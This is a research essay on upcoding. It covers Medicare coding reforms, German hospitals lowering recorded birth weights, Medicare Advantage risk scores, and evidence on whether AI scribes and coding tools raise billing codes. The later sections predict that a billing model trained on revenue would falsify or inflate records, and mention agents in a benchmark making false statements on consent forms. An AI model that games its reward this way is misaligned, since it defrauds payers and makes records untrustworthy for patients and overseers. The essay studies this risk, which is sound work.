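Medicare raises the price it pays for a diagnosis when treating it becomes more expensive. If hospitals then report the diagnosis more often, the reason may be the higher price or sicker patients. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a 1988 reform to separate these two explanations.

Many diagnosis-related groups came in pairs at the time. For an irregular heartbeat, for example, Medicare paid a higher rate if the patient was at least 70 or had complications, and a lower rate otherwise. Analysts then found that patients without complications cost about the same whatever their age, so Medicare dropped the age condition and recalculated the prices. On average, the higher price in each pair rose by 11% and the lower one fell by 6%, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the National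 Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. The reform changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions.

Dafny used a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991 and compared pairs of codes whose price gap had widened a lot with pairs whose gap had widened less. Hospitals moved patients into the better-paid code most often where the gap had grown most. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. In the working-paper version, Dafny estimated the extra revenue at $330–425 million a year.

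Hospitals didn't noticeably admit more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better. Except for elective diagnoses, they also didn't treat those patients more intensively, as measured by total costs, length of stay, operations and days in intensive care. They spread the extra money across care for patients with all kinds of diagnoses.

The main uncertainty is whether the newly coded complications were real. Before 1988, a hospital got the higher rate for a 75-year-old whether or not anyone recorded a complication. Afterwards it got that rate only if the claim listed a complication, so some of the increase must be real complications that coders had previously had no reason to list. The link between the increase and the size of the price gap shows that hospitals changed their coding for money, but not that the codes were false, since a hospital would also look hardest for real complications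 where they raised its payment most.

*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) compared coding at hospitals with different types of ownership. Doctors often struggle to distinguish ordinary pneumonia from a group of more serious respiratory infections, for which Medicare paid hospitals about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases given the highest-paying code rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Non-profit hospitals surrounded by for-profit ones had almost as large an increase as their neighbors.

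Hospitals that change owners may also change in other ways, such as the patients they attract. But the expensive code became much less common again after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made overusing it risky. Legal scrutiny wouldn't make serious infections rarer, so the drop suggests that hospitals had been overusing the code, though some may also have stopped reporting valid cases out of fear.

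Stricter anti-fraud enforcement lowered bills for some types of patients and hospitals, and doesn't seem to have harmed patients' health. Becker and Kessler (2004) found this by following older Medicare patients who went to hospital between 1994 and 1998 with any of six illnesses prone to abusive billing.

### The effort of writing a code

In 2007 Medicare introduced a finer set of payment groups, most of them with two or three levels of severity. To get the higher rates, hospitals had to record more detail about each patient, which takes staff time. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin compared hospitals that had adopted electronic medical records with those that hadn't. After the reform, those with electronic records reported relatively more of the top codes, but only for patients who didn't have surgery.

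The economists' explanation, that electronic records made detailed coding easier, is more convincing than the possibility that early buyers had managers who cared more about revenue. Such managers would presumably have pushed up the codes for surgical patients too. The economists also found that before the reform, hospitals reported complex diagnoses more often when these paid more, but after it they did not. By then, the effort of coding seems to have mattered more than the payment.

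Coding intensity kept rising. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analyzed nearly 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Stays at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, while the average stay remained at 4.9 days.

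To estimate how much of the growth came from changes in the patients, the researchers measured how top-level stays depended on age, existing illnesses, length of stay and hospital in a base year, then applied the same relationship to later patients. This predicted 19.4 top-level stays per 1,000 residents in 2019, an increase of 13%, which is about a third of the actual growth. The other two thirds was worth about $14.6 billion in payments that year, if the five states are typical of the country.

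Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because patients may have become sicker in ways that the data don't capture, but the true figure could be higher. Their measure of existing illnesses also comes from diagnosis codes, so if hospitals started recording those illnesses more fully, the calculation would count part of the change in coding as patients getting sicker.

Two of the fastest-growing codes may have grown for different reasons. Among pneumonia patients, the share with a common code for acute respiratory failure rose from 9.0% in 2016 to 16.7% in 2019. That diagnosis involves the same judgment call as the case of the 74-year-old woman with fast breathing, and a hospital can easily push it in one direction. Among heart failure patients, the share with a code for one specific type rose from 2.7% to 20.6%. Federal agencies had issued guidance in 2017 on how to specify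 the type, so much of that increase may come from doctors following the guidance.

Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare's audits detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding of this kind, and they infer that fraud is a minority of the total. But an auditor who compares a claim with the doctor's notes can't tell if the notes themselves are false.

### Birth weights that fell below the line

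Birth weights from German hospitals can help reveal false records, because a baby's weight doesn't depend on clinical opinion. Germany began paying hospitals by diagnosis-related group in 2003. For newborns, the payment depends partly on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. A hospital receives about €13,500 more for a baby recorded at 1,490 grams than for one recorded at 1,510 grams. Babies lose roughly a tenth of their weight in the first few days, so nobody can check the recorded birth weight afterwards.

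In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, Jürges and Köberlein (2015) examined national birth records from 1996 to 2010. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480–1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500–1,519 grams. True weights should fall about evenly into two such narrow bands. If R is the share of these babies recorded below the threshold, then R is 742/807, or 0.92, and the share of the babies in the upper band whom staff moved to the lower one is roughly

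2R − 1 = 0.84.

This estimate is too high if staff also lowered the recorded weights of some babies who weighed more than 1,519 grams. Jürges and Köberlein therefore estimated the total by fitting a smooth curve to the whole distribution of birth weights and counting the surplus of babies just below each threshold. They found that hospitals had shifted about 12,000 babies below a threshold between 2003 and 2010, which brought the hospitals an extra €114 million. The yearly number rose from 562 to 2,012, though about a third of hospitals had not yet joined the new payment system in 2003.

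Better scales or different rounding habits can't explain the pattern, because the records didn't shift at weights such as 1,100 or 1,700 grams, where the payment stays the same. They also didn't shift for stillborn babies, whose weight doesn't affect payment. The shift was much larger when a specialist in newborn care attended the birth, which usually meant the hospital would go on to treat the baby and collect the payment. Even before 2003, there was a smaller surplus below 1,000 and 1,500 grams, so payment wasn't the only reason to record a lower weight.

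Staff lowered weights selectively. Babies recorded just below a threshold tended to have been born earlier than their weight would suggest, and such babies need longer and more expensive care. A hospital has to treat the baby whatever weight it records, so one that only wanted money would have lowered the weights of babies who were cheaper to treat just as often. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the extra payment matched the extra cost. Staff also rarely lowered the weights of babies who were likely to die within days, but the fee schedule is enough to explain this, since the payment for those babies is low and doesn't depend on weight.

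The lower recorded weight didn't get the babies better care. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann (2017), in *Is it good to be too light?*, compared babies on either side of the thresholds, using all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011. At first, those just below seemed to receive more treatment and survive more often. At six of the eight thresholds, these advantages disappeared or reversed once the economists accounted for health at birth, left out babies who died on the first day and compared babies within the same hospital. They attribute the remaining differences, at 2,000 and 2,500 grams, to features of the babies they couldn't measure.

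In some countries, a baby's recorded birth weight can affect its care. Reif and colleagues cite studies from the United States and Chile in which babies just under 1,500 grams survived more often than slightly heavier ones, apparently because doctors treat "very low birth weight" as a reason to give more care.

### When the insurer is the applicant

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer itself has to submit records to get paid. It is the applicant, and the government is the gatekeeper. The government pays the insurer more for sicker members, because an insurer that received the same amount for everyone would try to avoid people with expensive illnesses. This is called risk adjustment. In simplified form,

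payment = C × r,

where C is a base amount, about $10,000 a year on average in 2014, and r is the member's risk score, which averages 1. The score depends on age, sex and the diagnoses reported in the previous year. Each diagnosis has a weight that reflects what patients with it cost in traditional Medicare. For several years, diabetes with acute complications added about $3,400 a year to the payment.

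*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) describes several ways an insurer can raise its members' scores without treating anyone. Reviewers can search doctors' notes for diagnoses missing from the claims, and the insurer can report these to the government without telling the doctor or the patient. A nurse can visit a member at home to record a chronic illness again, since last year's diagnosis no longer counts. Insurers can also pay groups of doctors according to the scores their diagnoses produce.

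High scores don't prove that any of this happened, because sicker people may choose private plans. Geruso and Layton solved this problem by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever type of plan they had.

Imagine a county with 1,000 people on Medicare. The 200 in private plans average 0.80 and the 800 in traditional Medicare average 1.05, so the county averages 1.00. Now 100 people who each score 0.90 switch to private plans. The private average rises to 0.83 and the traditional average rises to 1.07, although nobody's health or records have changed. The county average stays at 1.00. But if private plans add 0.064 to the score of everyone they enroll, the switch raises the county average by 0.0064. In symbols, the average score is

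r̂ + ρθ,

where r̂ is the average if everyone were in traditional Medicare, θ is the share of people in private plans and ρ is what private plans add. The slope as θ changes is therefore ρ.

The share of people in private Medicare plans grew quickly between 2006 and 2011, but by very different amounts in different counties. Across 3,128 counties, each 10-point rise in that share raised the average risk score by 0.64 points out of 100, so people in private plans had scores about 6.4% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. 39% of everyone on Medicare would have had to become diabetic for worse health to produce that increase.

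The timing also fits a change in coding. Because scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, someone who switches plans keeps the old score for a year, and the county averages rose only after that delay. Death rates and new cancer cases, which insurers don't report, didn't change with enrollment. By the second year the difference in scores had grown to 8.7%. It was about 16% in plans owned by hospitals or doctors. A separate comparison of people in Massachusetts before and after they joined Medicare at 65 gave similar results.

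Geruso and Layton's percentages compare the diagnoses recorded in private plans with those recorded in traditional Medicare, so they don't measure how accurate either set of records is. Traditional Medicare pays for most care outside hospitals by procedure, which gives doctors little reason to list every illness, and some of the additional diagnoses in private plans are real.

The latest official estimate has the same limitation. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher for people in private plans than for similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut the private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high and costs $22 billion. Overall, private plans cost Medicare $76 billion more than traditional coverage would, but most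 of the excess comes from enrolling people whose care costs less than their scores predict.

MedPAC estimated 14% for 2024 and attributes the fall mainly to a new formula for the scores. Coding intensity also varies widely among insurers under the same rules. In 2024, eight organizations had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was lower than the legally required cut corrects for.

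The industry disputes the size of the problem. The memo *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference in coding intensity at only 1.5–2%. Buck works for the Better Medicare Alliance, a group that promotes the private plans.

### Codes that nobody deleted

Federal prosecutors allege that some of the extra diagnoses were false. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes, according to HHS OIG's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2026). Kaiser said the settlement contained no admission of wrongdoing. In August, a Florida medical group agreed to pay $542 million. The Justice Department said the group had manufactured diagnoses from 2020 to 2024, as Parduhn (2026) reports in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees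 to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*.

Kaiser's doctors and insurance plans belong to one organization, and both were parties to the settlement. Their integration may explain why Kaiser has few prior authorization disputes. But when the government is the gatekeeper, the doctors and the insurer both gain from a higher risk score. Geruso and Layton's figure of 16% for plans owned by hospitals or doctors fits this explanation.

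Some cases concern codes that the organization failed to remove. The insurer Independence Blue Cross agreed to pay $22.5 million over inaccurate diagnoses from 2017 to 2021 that it allegedly hadn't withdrawn (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*). A smaller case also included a failure to delete false or invalid codes (Department of Justice, 2026, *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act*).

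An organization can raise its scores this way without inventing anything. Suppose an insurer's records omit 100 true diagnoses and contain 100 false ones of equal value. If reviewers correct every mistake, the total payment stays the same. If they look only for omissions, they add 100 true diagnoses, and the government pays for 100 too many. Insurers also correct only the errors that lose them money when they look for wrongful approvals but not wrongful denials.

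### Were the old records just incomplete?

Hospitals and insurers can argue that higher payments led them to record real illnesses that the old records left out, and they are partly right. MedPAC lists more comprehensive documentation among the causes of higher scores, and the 1988 reform gave hospitals a reason to record real complications.

But incomplete records can't explain the German birth weights, since filling in missing information doesn't involve subtracting 20 grams from a baby's weight. They also don't easily explain why the expensive pneumonia code became less common after the lawsuits.

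Adding accurate diagnoses can still cause overpayment, because the government set its prices using traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 30 people have an illness, and doctors in traditional Medicare record only the 10 worst cases, which cost an extra $3,000 each. The government will set the price of the diagnosis at about $3,000. The 20 milder cases cost only an extra $600 each. An insurer that accurately records all 30 receives about $90,000 for patients who cost an extra $42,000. Geruso and Layton add that recording everything takes resources, so a complete record can cost more than it is worth to patients.

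For a hospital training an AI, overpayment is a different problem from dishonesty. If the AI finds a true diagnosis that the doctor forgot to list, the claim is warranted and the AI has done its job. Most of these studies can't separate such improvements from false codes. They strongly support the prediction that records will shift towards whatever pays more. The evidence that records will become false is narrower and comes mainly from Germany, where a large payment depended on one number that nobody could check.

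### From hospital staff to trained models

The argument from this history to AI has three premises: payment depended on what hospitals and insurers recorded, the record was easier to change than the care, and organizations copied what succeeded. If the same conditions hold for an AI system trained on payers' decisions, we can expect it to change the record too.

The premise about payment applies to an AI system only if its reward rises with the payment. Hospitals earned more from a more expensive code, but a system that gets one point for every accepted claim gains nothing extra from it and may lose points because payers examine expensive claims more closely. The following invented figures are for a pneumonia patient whose breathing trouble is a borderline case.

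| Invented example | Pneumonia alone | Pneumonia with respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the payer accepts | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance that the payer accepts | 98% | 80% |
| Average reward at one point per acceptance | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average reward in dollars | $5,880 | $7,200 |

A system trained on approvals would leave out the respiratory failure even for some patients who have it, while one trained on revenue would include it even for some who don't. The incentive to include it is even stronger if a payer that rejects the respiratory failure still pays the $6,000 for pneumonia, because the higher code then brings in $8,400 on average. The evidence from hospitals therefore suggests that a system trained on revenue would upcode, and that one trained on approvals might do the opposite.

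A hospital could respond to a new price by changing its treatment, but a billing model that only writes text can change only the record. The model also makes records much cheaper to write, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that cheaper coding was followed by more top codes. This may not happen everywhere, since Geruso and Layton found no clear sign that private plans raised scores more in counties where more doctors' offices used electronic records.

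People also had reasons to hold back that a model may lack. German staff lowered some birth weights and left others alone, apparently because they wanted to feel they deserved the money, and American hospitals retreated when lawsuits began. A model has no license to lose, and a fine affects its training only if a developer builds the fine into the reward. Fines also come much later than a payer's decision, which usually arrives within months. Independence Blue Cross settled in 2026 over codes from as early as 2017. Developers train models to be honest, which may restrain them similarly, but that training didn't stop the agents in *BABA-Bench* from making false statements on consent forms.

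The evidence that organizations copied each other is indirect. Birth weight manipulation grew for years, and non-profit hospitals near for-profit ones coded much as their neighbors did. But none of these studies observed one hospital learning the practice from another, and the hospitals may have worked it out independently or hired the same consultants. With a trained model, the copying does not have to be inferred, because reinforcement learning reproduces rewarded behavior by design. An update can also simultaneously reach every hospital that uses the model.

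Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries during training. A German midwife could read the fee schedule and see that it paid more for a birth weight of 1,499 grams than for one of 1,500. A model that knows the payment rules could work out the same thing, but if it never exaggerates during training, it will never receive a reward for exaggerating.

Imitation doesn't have this limit, because the example answers can already contain the exaggeration. A model fine-tuned on German hospital records from 2008 would learn to report almost no birth weights between 1,500 and 1,519 grams. It would reproduce the false weights without being rewarded for them, and a developer who tested it against other records from the same hospitals would conclude that it was accurate.

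## Whether AI tools have raised billing codes without changing care

Many American hospitals now use AI to write doctors' notes or choose billing codes, and insurers say this has led to larger bills for the same care. Ambient scribes listen to a visit and draft the note. Coding tools search the patient's record, including laboratory results, for diagnoses that the hospital could bill.

The dispute mixes three claims: that coding intensity rose, that AI tools caused the rise, and that they did so because developers trained them on payers' approvals. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. For example, Crespin and colleagues measured growth in severe hospital stays before 2020, when these tools barely existed. And an AI trained only to write accurate notes would raise codes if doctors had been leaving things out.

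### The insurers' hospital data

The insurers' main evidence comes from Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined privately insured hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. It classified a stay as complex if the hospital billed it in a group that pays more for complications or additional illnesses. It also examined anemia after childbirth, which can move a maternity stay into a higher-paying group, and blood transfusions, a common treatment for that anemia.

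| Share of stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex, at the other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anemia code, at hospitals where it grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, at those same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code, at the other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, at those other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

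This is good evidence that coding intensity rose, since even the slower nine tenths of hospitals gained 4.2 points. The gap between the groups is less informative, because the researchers sorted hospitals by the same growth they were studying, and the fastest tenth of any varied group will be well ahead of the rest. If hospitals' increases followed a single bell curve with an average of 5.1 points and a standard deviation of 4.5, the top tenth would average 13 points and the rest 4.2, as in the table. The figures therefore don't show that a separate set of hospitals did something unusual.

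The fast-growing hospitals also started lower. The first 8.6 points of their 13-point rise brought them to the level where the other hospitals ended up. For anemia, it took the first 4.2 points of an 8.3-point rise. So perhaps half or more of the growth could be hospitals catching up on diagnoses they used to leave out. The rest took them past the other hospitals, so catching up could explain it only if those hospitals still record too few diagnoses.

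Wennberg and colleagues didn't measure which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from surveys, press releases and the timing of the growth, but the timing is weak evidence. They treat 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, yet in the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals, complex stays rose at nearly the same pace before and after the end of 2023, by 7.4 points in the six quarters before and 5.6 points in the five after. Hospitals may have switched on their tools at different times, which would blur any jump.

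Transfusions are an imperfect check on the anemia codes because doctors usually treat mild anemia with iron. Even the slower-growing hospitals had only about one transfusion for every seven anemia codes. The fast-growing ones went from one for every five codes to one for every ten. The ratio would fall whether they began to record mild cases or false ones.

An audit by one Blue Cross plan is more direct evidence. It covered a hospital system where anemia codes had risen from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The plan compared claims with patients' charts and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity stays in 2024 had a valid anemia code, so almost all of the increase was unwarranted.

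The insurer had a financial interest in that result, and its own obstetrician helped with the review. Wennberg and colleagues, who work for the insurers' data company, don't say how many charts were reviewed or what criteria were used. The plan also picked one of the most extreme systems in the country, so the 20% doesn't represent hospitals in general. Still, a reviewer would have to be very biased to judge four-fifths of the codes wrong if most of them were accurate.

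Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in hospital spending per member to coding intensity. They calculated what stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple cases had never changed, so their estimate counts any real increase in illness as coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* links as much as $2.3 billion in national spending to "AI-enabled coding practices", although the study had no data on AI use at individual hospitals.

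A newer study by the association, covering the period to the end of 2025, estimates that more complex billing added $942 million in costs over two years, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockages of the intestine rose 55% and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33%. Anemia diagnoses didn't lead to more transfusions in this study either.

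The gap between diagnoses and treatment, which the association takes as a sign of AI, isn't enough to show that AI is the cause, because human coders produced similar gaps in the 1980s and 1990s. A better reason to suspect AI is that many of these diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", the association wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Software can find every slightly abnormal result in a record, including many that a doctor would rightly ignore. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding there" but thought upcoding with technology was more likely, according to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026).

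### Doctors with and without a scribe

To find out whether AI raises billing codes, researchers need to know which doctors used it and when. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) had this information for 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, they compared how billing changed over time for adopters and non-adopters, using about 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025.

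The study measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. After adoption, doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they would have if they had followed the trend among doctors without one. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra weekly RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers didn't deny a larger share of these doctors' claims.

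UCSF reports that weekly RVUs rose 5.8% and weekly visits rose 2.8%. The doctors must therefore have started from about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.09 RVUs per visit. At that rate, the extra visits would account for 0.87 of the additional 1.81 RVUs, a little under half. Most of the rest presumably came from billing more per visit.

This is much better evidence about AI's effect than the insurers' data. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers adjusted for visit length, so longer appointments don't easily explain the higher value per visit. But doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have signed up first. Holmgren and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the doctors provided more care, recorded the same care more accurately or exaggerated it.

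A study of another scribe, Abridge, found a far larger effect. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, used a rollout in which a large academic health network gave doctors access at different times, without announcing the exact dates in advance. Access raised doctors' monthly output by about 20%, measured in RVUs for their own work. They had five or six more visits a month, and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5, the two highest billing levels.

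Aslim and colleagues conclude that the complex visits reflect real care and not coding intensity, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. This reasoning fails because more complete capture could raise codes without any change in care. The complex visits may also simply reflect the increase in total visits. If half of a doctor's visits are normally at levels 4 and 5, five or six extra visits will include about three at those levels.

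The financial effect may also be smaller than either study implies. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in another study of scribes, visits rose by 1.7% and the additional visit revenue averaged only $167.37 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year. Together, the studies make it likely that scribes raise billing somewhat, partly through more visits. None of them checked whether the higher codes were warranted.

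### Why unchanged denials don't show accuracy

UCSF says the unchanged denial rate suggests that the AI-written notes met payers' standards. They may well have, but meeting those standards doesn't show that the notes were accurate.

Suppose a group of doctors bills 1,000 visits, and the payer denies 60 of the claims for problems such as lapsed coverage. The doctors then adopt an AI scribe and bill 60 more visits at a high level.

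| Invented example | Before | After, if the scribe records real complexity | After, if the scribe exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits billed at a high level | 500 | 560 | 560 |
| Of these, unwarranted | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| Claims denied | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Denial rate | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The denial rate is the same in all three columns because the payer isn't checking what changed. For a routine office visit, it usually receives the codes but not the note. If it does ask for the note, the scribe wrote that too, so any symptom the scribe invented will appear in the evidence for the code. Such errors do occur. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a comparison of two scribes with ordinary documentation, in which both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

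An AI scribe might prevent as many denials by filling in missing details as it causes by exaggerating, which would leave the total unchanged. A payer may also downcode a visit, paying the lower amount without recording a denial.

A rise in denials wouldn't have proved upcoding either, because insurers who distrust AI may refuse more high-level claims whether or not the claims are accurate. As with any record of approvals, only an independent check of the visits could show whether an AI scribe had documented them accurately.

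### Office visits at six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

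These figures support the claim that codes rose, but they give little evidence about whether AI caused the rise. The study has no comparison group, and it begins years before most doctors had a scribe. Trilliant Health's own earlier national figures suggest that much of the growth would have happened anyway. In doctors' offices nationwide, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

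Trilliant Health considers fuller documentation the likely explanation and fraud an unlikely one, because fraud on this scale would require unrelated organizations to conspire. But organizations don't need to conspire if they all face the same prices. German hospitals shifted thousands of recorded birth weights below the payment thresholds with no sign that anyone coordinated them. Several health systems may also buy the same software, and its coding patterns would then appear in all their bills.

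Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (April 2026) is often cited as further confirmation. It states flatly that hospitals' use of AI is increasing billing intensity, but it reports on a private workshop and contains no new measurements. Part of its evidence is the Blue Cross research, so treating the two as independent would count some of the same data twice.

Its most quoted number is one health system's gain of $1,004 in revenue per provider per month after adopting a scribe. The figure comes from a validation report on products made by Suki, a scribe vendor. It amounts to about $12,000 a year, four times the estimate of Holmgren and colleagues, although prices and types of clinic may account for some of the difference. The number has since been repeated without its original source, including in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), which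 took it from a second report that the institute published in October.

The workshop comments are still some evidence. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, said that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity, according to Advisory Board (2026). Insurers have an obvious reason to say so, but providers risk payment cuts by admitting it. But they agreed only that codes had gone up, not that the codes were false. The institute itself writes that AI-assisted coding would raise costs "even if accurate".

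### The hospitals' reply

In August, the American Hospital Association responded to these accusations. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher codes to sicker patients, the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care, and changes in coding guidelines. The association also argues that AI makes records more accurate.

The association cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex a hospital's patients are, as evidence that patients are sicker. But the index is based on the same payment groups that are in dispute. If a hospital adds an anemia code that moves a patient into a higher group, its index goes up even if the patient is healthy. The population is aging, but slowly, and aging is unlikely to explain why anemia codes would triple among new mothers at some hospitals and barely change at others.

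The movement of simple cases to outpatient care is a stronger argument. If a hospital has 500 complex stays out of 1,000 and 100 of the simple ones move to a clinic, its complex share rises from 50% to 55.6% with no change in coding. To produce the 4.2-point rise at most hospitals in the Blue Cross data, about 16% of simple stays would have to move to outpatient care in three years, which is plausible. For the fastest-growing tenth, 41% would have to move, which is much harder to believe.

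A count of complex stays per 1,000 insured people would help test the association's explanation, because moving simple cases elsewhere doesn't change that number, but Wennberg and colleagues published only shares of stays. Their maternity figures are harder to explain this way, since few births can move to an outpatient clinic.

In 2021, new rules based the billing level of an office visit on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent, and put less weight on the patient's history and physical exam. This change came in the middle of Trilliant Health's study period and could explain much of its results. It can't explain why doctors with a scribe at UCSF pulled ahead of colleagues who worked under the same rules in the same weeks. It also doesn't apply to the payment groups for hospital stays.

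The most convincing argument is that the tools produce better records. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, write that busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe, and they point out that such increases needn't be upcoding. Companies that sell the tools make the same argument, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The Blue Cross data also fit this argument, since the fast-growing hospitals started from a low level.

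Longer notes are weaker evidence that AI tools have raised billing codes without changing care. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study that linked scribes to slightly less time spent on notes, but longer notes. The extra text could be facts that doctors used to omit or padding that makes a visit look more complicated. The audit of anemia codes is evidence against the explanation that records have improved, but only at one extreme hospital system.

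If AI corrects years of missing diagnoses, as this argument holds, then it raises codes, and hospitals and insurers disagree only about whether the new codes are warranted. The American Hospital Association calls the link between AI and coding intensity unsubstantiated, which is hard to reconcile with its praise of AI for recording patients more fully.

The association adds that insurers themselves inflate diagnoses when the government is paying. Evidence from Medicare Advantage supports this, but it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are accurate.

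### Whether training on approvals played a part

None of these studies tests whether training on payers' decisions raised billing codes. A tool could raise them without such training if it records more of what happens in a visit, if it is instructed to look for billable diagnoses, or if a hospital's managers accept its higher-paying suggestions and ignore the rest.

The limited public information about Abridge, a leading AI scribe, suggests that it isn't trained on approvals. According to Aslim and colleagues, its models don't learn automatically from doctors' edits. Before the company releases a new version, clinicians compare its notes with the current version's without knowing which is which, judging quality rather than payment. But this is only one company's scribe, and coding tools are more closely tied to revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite a coding company that advertises a return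 of five dollars for every dollar spent.

Payment can also influence which tools hospitals use, even if it isn't in any tool's training data. *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) reports the Peterson institute's view that AI has spread fastest where it suits fee-for-service payment. Hospitals that keep the tools with the best financial returns will tend to end up with ones that code more intensively, even if every developer trained its model only to be accurate.

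If payers refuse expensive diagnoses more often, as in the invented pneumonia case, simply rewarding a tool for approvals shouldn't raise its codes. A reward based on revenue fits the observed rise better. Training on approvals would lead a tool to code identical patients differently depending on what each insurer tended to accept, and to change those codes when the insurer changed its rules. Nobody has published a search for that pattern.

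### Data that would separate the claims

To learn whether codes rose faster than illness, researchers need a measure of illness that doesn't come from billing. For anemia after childbirth, they can use laboratory measurements of hemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Clinicians could review random births from 2022 and 2025, at hospitals where anemia codes rose quickly and hospitals where they rose slowly, without knowing the year, the hospital or the code. They should include mothers who had no anemia code, because an audit of coded cases alone can't find missing diagnoses. If 12% of mothers at the hospitals with the fast rise had anemia in both years, the old records were incomplete, but if only 4% did, most of the new codes are false.

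To learn whether AI caused the change, researchers need to know when each hospital or doctor started using each tool. Some insurers may already have much of this information, since insurers at the Peterson workshop described an immediate jump in coding when hospitals activated AI. They could publish claims from before and after those dates, alongside claims from hospitals that hadn't yet adopted a tool. A health system that can't give every doctor a scribe at once could also choose at random who gets one first, so that the first users aren't just the keen doctors who volunteered.

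For scribes, reviewers could compare the signed note with a recording of the visit, as Dai and colleagues recommend. Trilliant Health also argues that insurers could settle the question by auditing these records. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days. An insurer that questions a bill six months later would have only the note, so someone would have to choose the sample and save the recordings within that 30-day period.

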